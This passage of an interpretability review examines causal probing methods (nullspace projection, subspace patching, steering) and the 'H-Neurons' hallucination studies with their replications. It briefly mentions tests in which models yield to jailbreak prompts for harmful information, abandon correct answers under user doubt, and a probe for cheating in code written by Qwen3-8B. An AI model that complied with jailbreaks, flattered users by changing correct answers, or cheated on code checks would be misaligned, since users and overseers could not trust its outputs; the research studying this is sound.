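These are very large effects for one or two neurons in models of this size. They contrast with the 0.2% for the French neuron, but the two experiments used different measures. The French experiment averaged over all the tokens in a passage, most of which may not depend on knowing the language, while this one used only the token where the model gives its verdict. It also reversed the neurons' signal, which should have a larger effect than removing it. Even so, the average margin favoured the correct answer in all four models, so the rest of the network carried enough information to outweigh the reversed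 neurons. All the statements used one prompt template, and the team kept only pairs that the model had classified correctly.

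## Removing or swapping the decoded information

Ablating the units a probe selected ignores the weights the probe gives them. A linear probe reads only the weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the activations $h$, so its prediction depends on how far $h$ extends along one direction, that of $w$. A researcher can remove that part of the activations and keep the rest:

$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

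Projecting out a probe's direction makes its weighted sum zero on every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. This is the same as zeroing the unit when the probe uses only one, but for a five-unit probe it removes just one combination of the five activations, and a new probe might still decode the property from what is left.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured how much worse it performed.

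They tested BERT on six grammatical properties, changing the 768 activations for each word just before BERT turns them into a prediction of that word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT originally produced the right word 94% of the time. The results, with accuracies in per cent, were these:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe | Always guessing | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
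|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Elazar and colleagues' main finding was that a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT's output depended on the property. Probes found phrase boundaries easily, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's predictions. The study also found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the harm done by removing a property. This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, because with only six properties, a rank correlation had to be nearly 0.9 to be significant.

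The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing any 738 of BERT's 768 directions destroys its predictions. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger. In a second experiment, the team hid each word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context. Removing the 12-tag part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In one case BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. One would expect such errors from a model that had lost information about word classes.

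The phrase-boundary result applies only to the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used the boundaries by then. When words were hidden, removing boundary information from certain middle layers did more damage than removing it from the last layer.

### What a removal can miss, and what else it can delete

Removing a property can show whether a model uses it only if the removal eliminates all of that property (completeness) and leaves other properties alone (selectivity, which means something different for probes).

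INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. The later layers had evidently restored the information to a form that a linear probe could detect. So the model may still be using a property even if removing it this way doesn't affect the output.

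Removal can also delete too much. Suppose that a layer has two activations. The first is +1 if the subject of a sentence is singular and −1 if it is plural, and the second does the same for the noun just before the verb. The two nouns agree in number in 90% of the training sentences, and the model uses only the second activation to choose its verb. INLP first finds and removes the subject's number. A new probe can then predict the subject's number from the second activation with 90% accuracy, so INLP removes that too. The model then fails at choosing verbs, although it never used the subject's number. This is unavoidable because INLP stops only when nothing correlated with the property remains.

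Elazar and colleagues checked for such losses by giving the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retraining the output layer. When the words were visible, accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations. But the label can also compensate for unrelated losses. When the words were hidden, restoring the 12-tag label raised accuracy to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, because the label gave BERT the true word class of the hidden word.

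Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both requirements on BERT, using the number of the subject and the number of the noun before the verb. They trained separate "validation" probes on sentences in which the two properties were independent. If $\hat P$ is the validation probe's prediction for the target property after an intervention, and $P^*$ is the prediction a perfect intervention would produce, then completeness for a swap is

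$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|\hat P(z) - P^*(z)\right|.$$

For a swap from singular to plural, $P^*$ gives plural a probability of 1. For a removal, $P^*$ is 50% each, and the team rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other property changes, also on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. In the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting, the scores were these:

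| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the activations to the opposite side of each classifier's decision boundary instead of projecting them onto it. In most settings, it reduced BERT's accuracy on the verb from 98.6% to almost zero. The nonlinear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, so a linear method's failure in a middle layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property there.

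Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores badly because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the validation probes were not trained on activations like those removal produces. The completeness score may also understate what removal achieves. If a validation probe assigns 90% probability to "singular" on every altered input, its predictions contain no information about number, but its completeness is only 0.2 because a perfect score requires a probability of 50%. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used the same measures on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and reports perfect completeness for its own swapping method, HDMI.

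### Patching along a direction

A swap can also take its new value from a real input. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on inputs $A$ and $B$, then patching from $A$ into $B$ along $v$ gives

$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patched activations match $A$ along $v$ and $B$ in every perpendicular direction. Researchers can take $v$ from a probe or learn it with a method such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts $v$ until patching along it changes the output as swapping the property should. Unlike probe training, DAS uses the model's output to find $v$.

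Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace of a model's activations can produce the expected change in behaviour even when the patched part of the model doesn't normally contribute to that behaviour. This requires one direction that varies with the property but doesn't affect later layers, and a second, dormant direction that stays constant on ordinary inputs but would affect later layers if it changed.

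Suppose that a component has two units with activations $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$, where $x$ is either +1 or −1. The signal $x$ also reaches the output by a route that bypasses the component, and the output is

$$y = x + 2h_2.$$

Normally $y = x$, and the component contributes nothing. Now patch from an input with $x = 1$ into one with $x = -1$, along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, so their values along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$, and

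$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1), \qquad y = -1 + 2 = 1.$$

Patching along $v$ flips the output even though $v$ does not carry the signal. The patch uses the variation in $h_1$ to change $h_2$, which puts the component in a state, $(0, 1)$, that no input produces. Patching $h_1$ alone changes nothing because the output does not depend on it, and patching $h_2$ alone changes nothing because it is 0 on both inputs. Patching the whole component also changes nothing.

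Patching along the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes $y$ by −2, which cancels the +2 from the first patch. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove more generally that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

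### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 on the task with Mary and John, where the model relies partly on a signal for which name came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the activations of an MLP layer and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier research had found that the MLP layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

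The layer's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on its output. This let the team split the MLP direction into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. They split the residual stream direction similarly, based on what three important attention heads read. In the table, a loss of 100% means that the model's average margin in favour of the correct name fell to zero.

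| What they patched | Margin lost | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, only the part read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, only the part ignored | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, only the part read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual direction, only the part ignored | 13.9% | 0.4% |

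The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, as in the two-unit example. The residual direction kept nearly all of its effect, and earlier heads that produce the name-order signal wrote to it. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. A random layer can't have learned anything about names, so the success of a learned patch is poor evidence that the layer represents the name order.

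Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and called the effect a simple fact about the geometry of representations. Their main technical objection was that directions Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also fail the splitting test. In the original version of the toy network, a third unit, $h_3 = x$, provides the bypass, so the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$. The third unit carries the signal, but the part of its direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this vector without rescaling it retains only 20% of the effect.

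The objection depends on the length of that vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and when the vector is rescaled to that length, the patch retains 100% of the effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it removes the objection. The illusory direction behaves similarly, retaining 40% without rescaling and 100% with it, so the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network at either scale. The network has only one output, so the part of a direction that affects the output always lies along the same line.

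The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the output matrix uses at most 768 dimensions and ignores the rest. The ignored dimensions make up at least three quarters of the space, so on average they contain at least that share of the squared length of a single neuron's direction. A large ignored part is therefore not suspicious in itself, and the neuron can still have a real effect through the remainder.

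Wu and colleagues also argued that an intervention that flips only 4.2% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. They noted that a 46.7% loss in the margin can leave every answer unchanged, and that DAS often succeeded about 85% of the time in their own experiments. Makelov and colleagues considered the margin more informative, because several components with partial effects could together change the answer. The two teams agree that the signal is stronger in the residual stream than in the MLP layer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, their direction flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer.

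In a further experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed the facts the model stated, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction was fitted and tested on the same single pair of facts. This is a serious weakness, because a direction that only forces one particular answer would pass the test.

The whole-layer patch is the best evidence against the MLP direction, because it doesn't depend on how one splits the direction. Copying everything in the layer from the other sentence did not move the answer toward the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two real signals that cancel each other out. But they expect similar directions in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a signal, and it is hard to believe that all of these layers contain pairs of signals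 that cancel perfectly. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, a 2025 paper, avoids some of the risk by choosing directions that vary independently of one another, rather than those with the largest patching effect, and by patching in the residual stream.

Patching even the good residual direction had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS often produces this kind of excess because its training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. In a small Qwen model given film reviews, patching a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend reporting the effect of patching the whole state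 alongside that of each learned patch, since a larger effect is not in itself stronger evidence.

### Steering

Steering adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, usually to make a model's output more positive, more truthful or the like. For a small $\alpha$, the change in the output is roughly

$$\alpha \times (\text{sensitivity of the output along } v).$$

This formula does not depend on how much the activations vary along $v$ on ordinary inputs. In the two-unit example, $h_2$ is zero on every input, yet adding 1 to it changes an output of −1 to +1. Successful steering therefore shows that changing the activations along a direction can change the output, but the model may never use that direction on ordinary inputs.

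The evidence that the model uses the sentiment neuron is stronger than it would be for a dormant direction, because the neuron's value also varies with sentiment in ordinary reviews. Since it is a single unit, its variation and its effect can't come from two different units, as they do in the diagonal patch. Other units could still cancel its normal contribution, and the model would not ordinarily hold it at one value throughout a review.

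Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that interventions often produce activations unlike those the model normally produces, even if each inserted value is ordinary on its own. Suppose that the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius $r$ centred on the origin. Combining the first unit's value from $(r, 0)$ with the second's from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from its centre. They also found divergent activations in practice when they patched along average differences, used sparse autoencoders or applied DAS.

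A departure from normal activations is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. Using such a pathway may be acceptable if the aim is only to control the output. To claim that the model normally uses the direction, a researcher should also show that changes along it have an effect when they are the size that normally occurs, that earlier components write to it, and that removing it damages the behaviour.

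### Taking a truth probe apart

*Decodability is Not Causality* studies a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Earlier research had tested the effect of truth directions on model outputs, and projecting this probe's direction out of layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's True/False answers. The paper therefore tests which components of the direction produce this effect, rather than whether the model uses the direction at all.

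The researchers told the model to answer 1,600 factual statements incorrectly. They then ranked the 16,384 features of the sparse autoencoder in two ways. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ its activation, $w$ the probe's weights and $M$ the model's preference for "True" over "False", the two scores are

$$|w \cdot d_i| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|.$$

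The first measures alignment with the probe, and the second measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. The two top-100 lists overlapped by about 12%, and the overlap was similar for the top 16 and the top 200.

Removing 16 shared features, which ranked highly on both lists, flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

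Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the features. They chose the shared features partly because the output was sensitive to them, and excluded the most sensitive features from the probe-only group. In a fairer comparison without that exclusion, the 16 features most aligned with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers, while 16 shared features flipped 12.1%. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% and probe-only features 8.5%.

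Neither sensitivity alone nor the size of the change explains the advantage of the shared features. The 16 features with the highest sensitivity flipped only 5.4%. The 16 features most aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the length of the residual stream, while the shared features made up only 5.7%. The 16 features chosen by combining the probe's weights with feature activity flipped the most, at 17.6%. This was almost as much as removing the entire direction, even though the researchers had not used the output to choose these features.

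Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which explains some of the imbalance, but "True" answers were also more likely to change (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). The shared features may partly promote the answer "True" rather than represent whether the statement is true. The share of answers that changed also varied by subject, from 24% for Spanish–English translations to none for animal classes. Removing more features did not always change more answers. The share that changed peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed.

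The researchers also considered an ordinary logistic-regression probe. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% as they varied the penalty on its weights, but they left it out because its 30 most important features changed almost completely between the weakest and strongest penalties. A second test, on a probe for cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, failed because the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features changed the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but had almost no effect on its predictions on the original activations.

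### Puzzle-solving models

In some models, the directions a probe finds seem to matter no more than random ones. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, studied a 27-million-parameter model that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states, one quickly and one slowly. Linear probes on the slow state detected violations of Sudoku's rules with about 88% accuracy and valid paths through mazes with 96%. But projecting out the probes' directions had almost no effect on the solutions, similar to the effect of projecting out random directions.

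The states themselves clearly affect the model's answers. Zeroing the slow state at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 points and the share of valid maze paths by 32.5 points. In the mazes, probes could read path validity from both states, but probe accuracy did not predict the effect of copying each state from another maze. From the fourth step onward, copying the fast state lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while copying the slow state had little effect until the last step.

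Despite the null result for the probes' directions, the model may still use the information the probes decoded without depending on those particular directions. Each state has 512 numbers per position, and projecting out a probe's direction once can leave the same information elsewhere in the state, which is why Elazar and colleagues had to repeat the operation.

Removing sparse autoencoder features hurt the model's performance more than removing the probes' directions, but removing the most active features did about as much damage as removing random ones. On Sudoku, removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random features lowered it by 3.4. In a version of the model trained with gradients through more of its recurrent steps, both removals lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the states.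 But they ranked features by activity, not by their effect on the output, so they could have missed a small set of influential features.

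## Hallucination neurons tested at each step of the inference

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible statement that is false. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict when this will happen. They concluded that these neurons drive over-compliance, a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety, and that the neurons form before a model learns to follow instructions. Their paper makes all five kinds of claim, from decoding to mechanism, and at least four other teams have since tested some of its claims.

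### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues gave each model general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times per question. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 for which it always gave a wrong answer rather than a response such as "I don't know". They then used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that gave the answer.

They scored every neuron by the size of its contribution to its layer's output at each token:

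$$c_j = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{out},j}\,a_j\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{out}}\,a\rVert},$$

where $W_{\text{out},j}$ is column $j$ of the output matrix. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 and the whole layer adds one of length 10, the neuron scores 0.02. The score ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes towards the right answer scores the same as one that pushes equally hard against it.

For each response, the team averaged these scores over the answer words and, separately, over the remaining words. They then trained an L1-penalised logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true responses. This comparison makes the regression less likely to select neurons that are active in every answer. The neurons with positive weights, which contribute more to false answers, are the "H-Neurons". In Gemma-3-4B, a small open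 model from Google, about 35 of the 348,160 MLP neurons were H-Neurons.

Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out responses and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Including TriviaQA performance favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without answering worse.

### What the classifier detects

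The team compared each classifier with one trained on an equal number of random neurons. The test sets for factual questions held equal numbers of true and false responses, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Model | Selected neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA, random | TriviaQA, selected | Invented things, random | Invented things, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
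| Mistral-7B | 35 | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

The selected neurons also did better than random neurons in all six models on web questions (NQ-Open) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). The one exception in 24 comparisons is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine that does not exist. These questions may be a poor test of hallucination. The right response is presumably to decline, so a classifier could succeed just by distinguishing answers from refusals. That might explain how random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

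Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma-3-4B and its medical variant MedGemma-4B, training a separate classifier on each of the three factual datasets. They report AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random correct answer. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

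Cavus and colleagues say that their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, where their AUROC was 0.311 and 0.474 above chance. They set these gaps against original gaps of 0.149 and 0.150. But the original gaps are differences in accuracy between selected and random neurons, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable. (Cavus and colleagues attribute the original figures to a different model family, but they match the results for Gemma-3-4B.)

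A closer comparison uses only classifiers trained on TriviaQA and averages the re-test's accuracy on true and false responses. By this measure, the re-test scored 71.2% on TriviaQA (76.9% in the original), 65.3% on NQ-Open (70.7% in the original), and 78.1% on BioASQ (71.0% in the original). The re-test therefore roughly replicates the original detection accuracy, and the decoding claim holds for short factual questions.

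The result does not extend to every kind of error. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six tasks in five models, including legal questions, moral judgements and finding vulnerabilities in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. Some classifiers did much worse than chance, including one trained on code that had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that hallucination has opposing mechanisms in different domains. A simpler possibility is that, on tasks with two possible answers, the neurons track which answer the model gives. Such a neuron will predict errors if most of them fall on one answer, but its predictions will be reversed on a task where most fall on the other.

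Even on factual questions, it is unclear what the selected neurons represent. Questions that a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure things than those it always gets right, so neurons that respond to rare names, or to the model's uncertainty, could distinguish the two groups without representing falsehood. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would help, but both teams discarded every question that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined to answer could enter their data as a hallucination.

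### Whether the signal is in these neurons

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for claims that a sparse probe has localized a property. Three of them examine the selection within one dataset, with these results for Gemma:

| Diagnostic | Grounds for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
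| Average overlap between selections on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 selection that also ranks highest under an L2 penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selection. Since the L1 penalty keeps an arbitrary member of a correlated group, another neuron might have predicted equally well. But a correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share only about half their variance, so the partner could be a worse predictor. The scores of neurons in the same layer also have the same denominator, which can create correlations between otherwise unrelated neurons. It would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons have such partners, but Cavus and colleagues do not report the number.

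For the second diagnostic, they resampled the original training set with replacement five times and repeated the selection on each sample. Overlap is the number of neurons in both of two selections divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten neurons share six or seven. That is far more than chance, since two random sets of ten would almost never share any, but about a third of the list still changes with the sample.

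A selection can be more stable than this and still leave out many neurons that carry the signal. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used L1 selection to find units that distinguish AI-written from human text. With 7,500 examples for each text generator, the overlap between selections averaged 0.67 to 0.76. They chose the penalty and sample size to make the selections stable, and their training sets overlapped heavily, which also helps. But a classifier that used all the units lost little accuracy when the selected units were replaced with their averages. This ablation changed only the classifier's inputs, so it shows that the information is redundant but not what BERT uses.

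The third diagnostic refits the classifier with an L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights and so divides weight among near-copies of a neuron. Ten near-copies may each get so little weight that they all rank below a weaker neuron with no copies. The low overlap therefore supports the correlation result but is not independent evidence of a problem.

Another diagnostic is to compare the neurons selected across datasets and models, where an overlap near zero is grounds for concern. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so the neurons selected on those two datasets evidently carry related signals.

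Some neurons recurred across selections, including neuron 4146 in layer 16, which was selected in Gemma for TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating it alone but did not do so. Its recurrence makes it a better candidate than most of the selected neurons, although the two models are too closely related for their results to count as independent evidence.

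Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, compared selected and random neurons at many set sizes, using medical questions and four models. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets of fewer than about 50. By about 300 neurons, random sets from the same layer did equally well. In PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, 500 random neurons reached an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.767 for the best selected set.

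This result is partly an artefact of pooling four datasets. PMC-LLaMA answered incorrectly on 7% of the questions in one dataset and 75% in another. Its published error counts imply that predicting errors from the dataset alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76, so random neurons could predict errors well just by distinguishing question styles. The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B is stronger because the dataset alone would give only about 0.67. On that model, 500 random neurons reached 0.859 and the best selected set reached 0.863.

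Vankadaru and colleagues also fitted an L1-penalised classifier to Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier kept 3,046 neurons from a single layer, whereas Gao and colleagues selected about nine from the whole model. The two studies used different questions and scoring, but they also used different penalties and amounts of data, which both affect how many neurons a classifier keeps. A small selection is therefore not evidence that the model itself concentrates the information in a few neurons.

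Some neurons clearly predict hallucination better than others, and choosing them well matters when the probe uses very few. But the stronger claim, that the signal is in these neurons and not equally available in many others, does not hold.

### What the scaling experiment measured

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. They measured how often the model complied in four situations:

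- A question has a false premise, such as one about the feathers of cats, and the model answers without correcting it.
- A passage in the prompt contains false information, and the model adopts it.
- A user doubts a correct answer, and the model changes it to a wrong one.
- A user asks for harmful information in a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training, and the model provides it.

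Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, or roughly 9 and 7 points over the whole range. The rise was not always steady. Gemma-3-4B, for instance, yielded to a doubtful user more often at first and then less often as the factor increased.

Most of these tests do not measure hallucination. The false-premise questions come closest, because a model that describes a cat's feathers is making something up. In the false-passage test, the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passage, so a higher score could mean that the model follows the passage more faithfully. Gao and colleagues do not report how scaling changed the number of false answers to ordinary factual questions, although they measured performance on TriviaQA under suppression when choosing the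 penalty. They acknowledge that simple suppression or amplification "proves insufficient for effective control".

Gao and colleagues also report no results for scaling random neurons as a control. They compared the selected neurons with random ones only as inputs to a classifier. Scaling could produce some of the same effects by damaging the model generally, because a model that reasons less well will miss more false premises and more often replace a right answer with a wrong one. General damage is a less natural explanation for the lower compliance when the neurons were suppressed. The change in compliance in both directions is therefore some evidence of an effect specific to these neurons, but without a control nobody can say how much of the change is specific to them.

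### Suppressing the neurons on factual questions

Cavus and colleagues did use control neurons, in the remaining diagnostic. They set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, and compared the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The percentages of correct answers were these:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
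|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

The paper concludes that suppressing the selected neurons has a statistically significant effect that suppressing random neurons does not reproduce. But the significance test compared suppression with the unchanged model, not with the random control. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the selected neurons were suppressed and by 1.4 points when random neurons were. The 1.0-point difference corresponds to five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, but in the opposite direction. These results are too weak to show an effect specific to the selected neurons.

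Accuracy also changed in the wrong direction. If the neurons caused hallucinations, suppressing them should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it. Instead, accuracy fell both when Cavus and colleagues suppressed the neurons and when they doubled them, which is more like the effect of disturbing a working model. They did not test the models' general abilities after the intervention, and they note that general damage could explain the result.

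Three differences from the original method make the drop harder to interpret:

- Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Any neurons with negative weights would have been more active in correct answers, so suppressing them might well reduce accuracy.
- The re-test used a fixed penalty and so skipped the step that favours neurons the model can lose safely.
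- Refusals counted as incorrect. A less compliant model might decline to answer more often, which could lower its accuracy even if it also made fewer false statements.

Vaddi and Vaddi measured the hallucination rate itself in three models, using 200 held-out questions per task. Zeroing the selected neurons' activations raised the rate by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and tripling them lowered it by 0.06 points. Intervening on random neurons also had almost no effect. Vankadaru and colleagues found little difference between steering selected neurons and steering random ones in medical models. The output changed by 0.012 on their measure with selected neurons and by 0.008 with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. None of their 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering, although several had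 fewer than 50 hallucinated examples.

### A more favourable result with fake citations

The best evidence that suppressing such neurons can reduce false answers comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to list academic references from memory and looked for neurons that predicted errors in each part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. They selected neurons more carefully than the original study did, using an elastic net, which copes better with correlated neurons, and repeating the fit on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons that appeared in over 60% of the fits. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met this standard.

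Suppressing the 224 title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the 78 author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Suppressing random neurons lowered these shares to 59.9% and 15.3%. These changes are in the direction one would expect if the neurons contributed to hallucination.

But each condition had only about 100 references, so the improvement in titles is only six or seven references and could easily be chance. Suppressing the neurons for the year and the venue lowered accuracy on those fields. Across all five fields, the advantage over suppressing random neurons had a p-value of 0.062. The effects weren't specific to each field either, because suppressing the year neurons raised accuracy on authors to 23.2%, almost as much as suppressing the author neurons did.

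The large drop from random suppression is puzzling, since the neurons made up at most 0.013% of the total and random suppression did almost nothing in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold had a much larger effect, reducing correct titles to 4.7%. It also reduced correct author lists to zero, which suggests general damage. The team did not amplify random neurons as a control.

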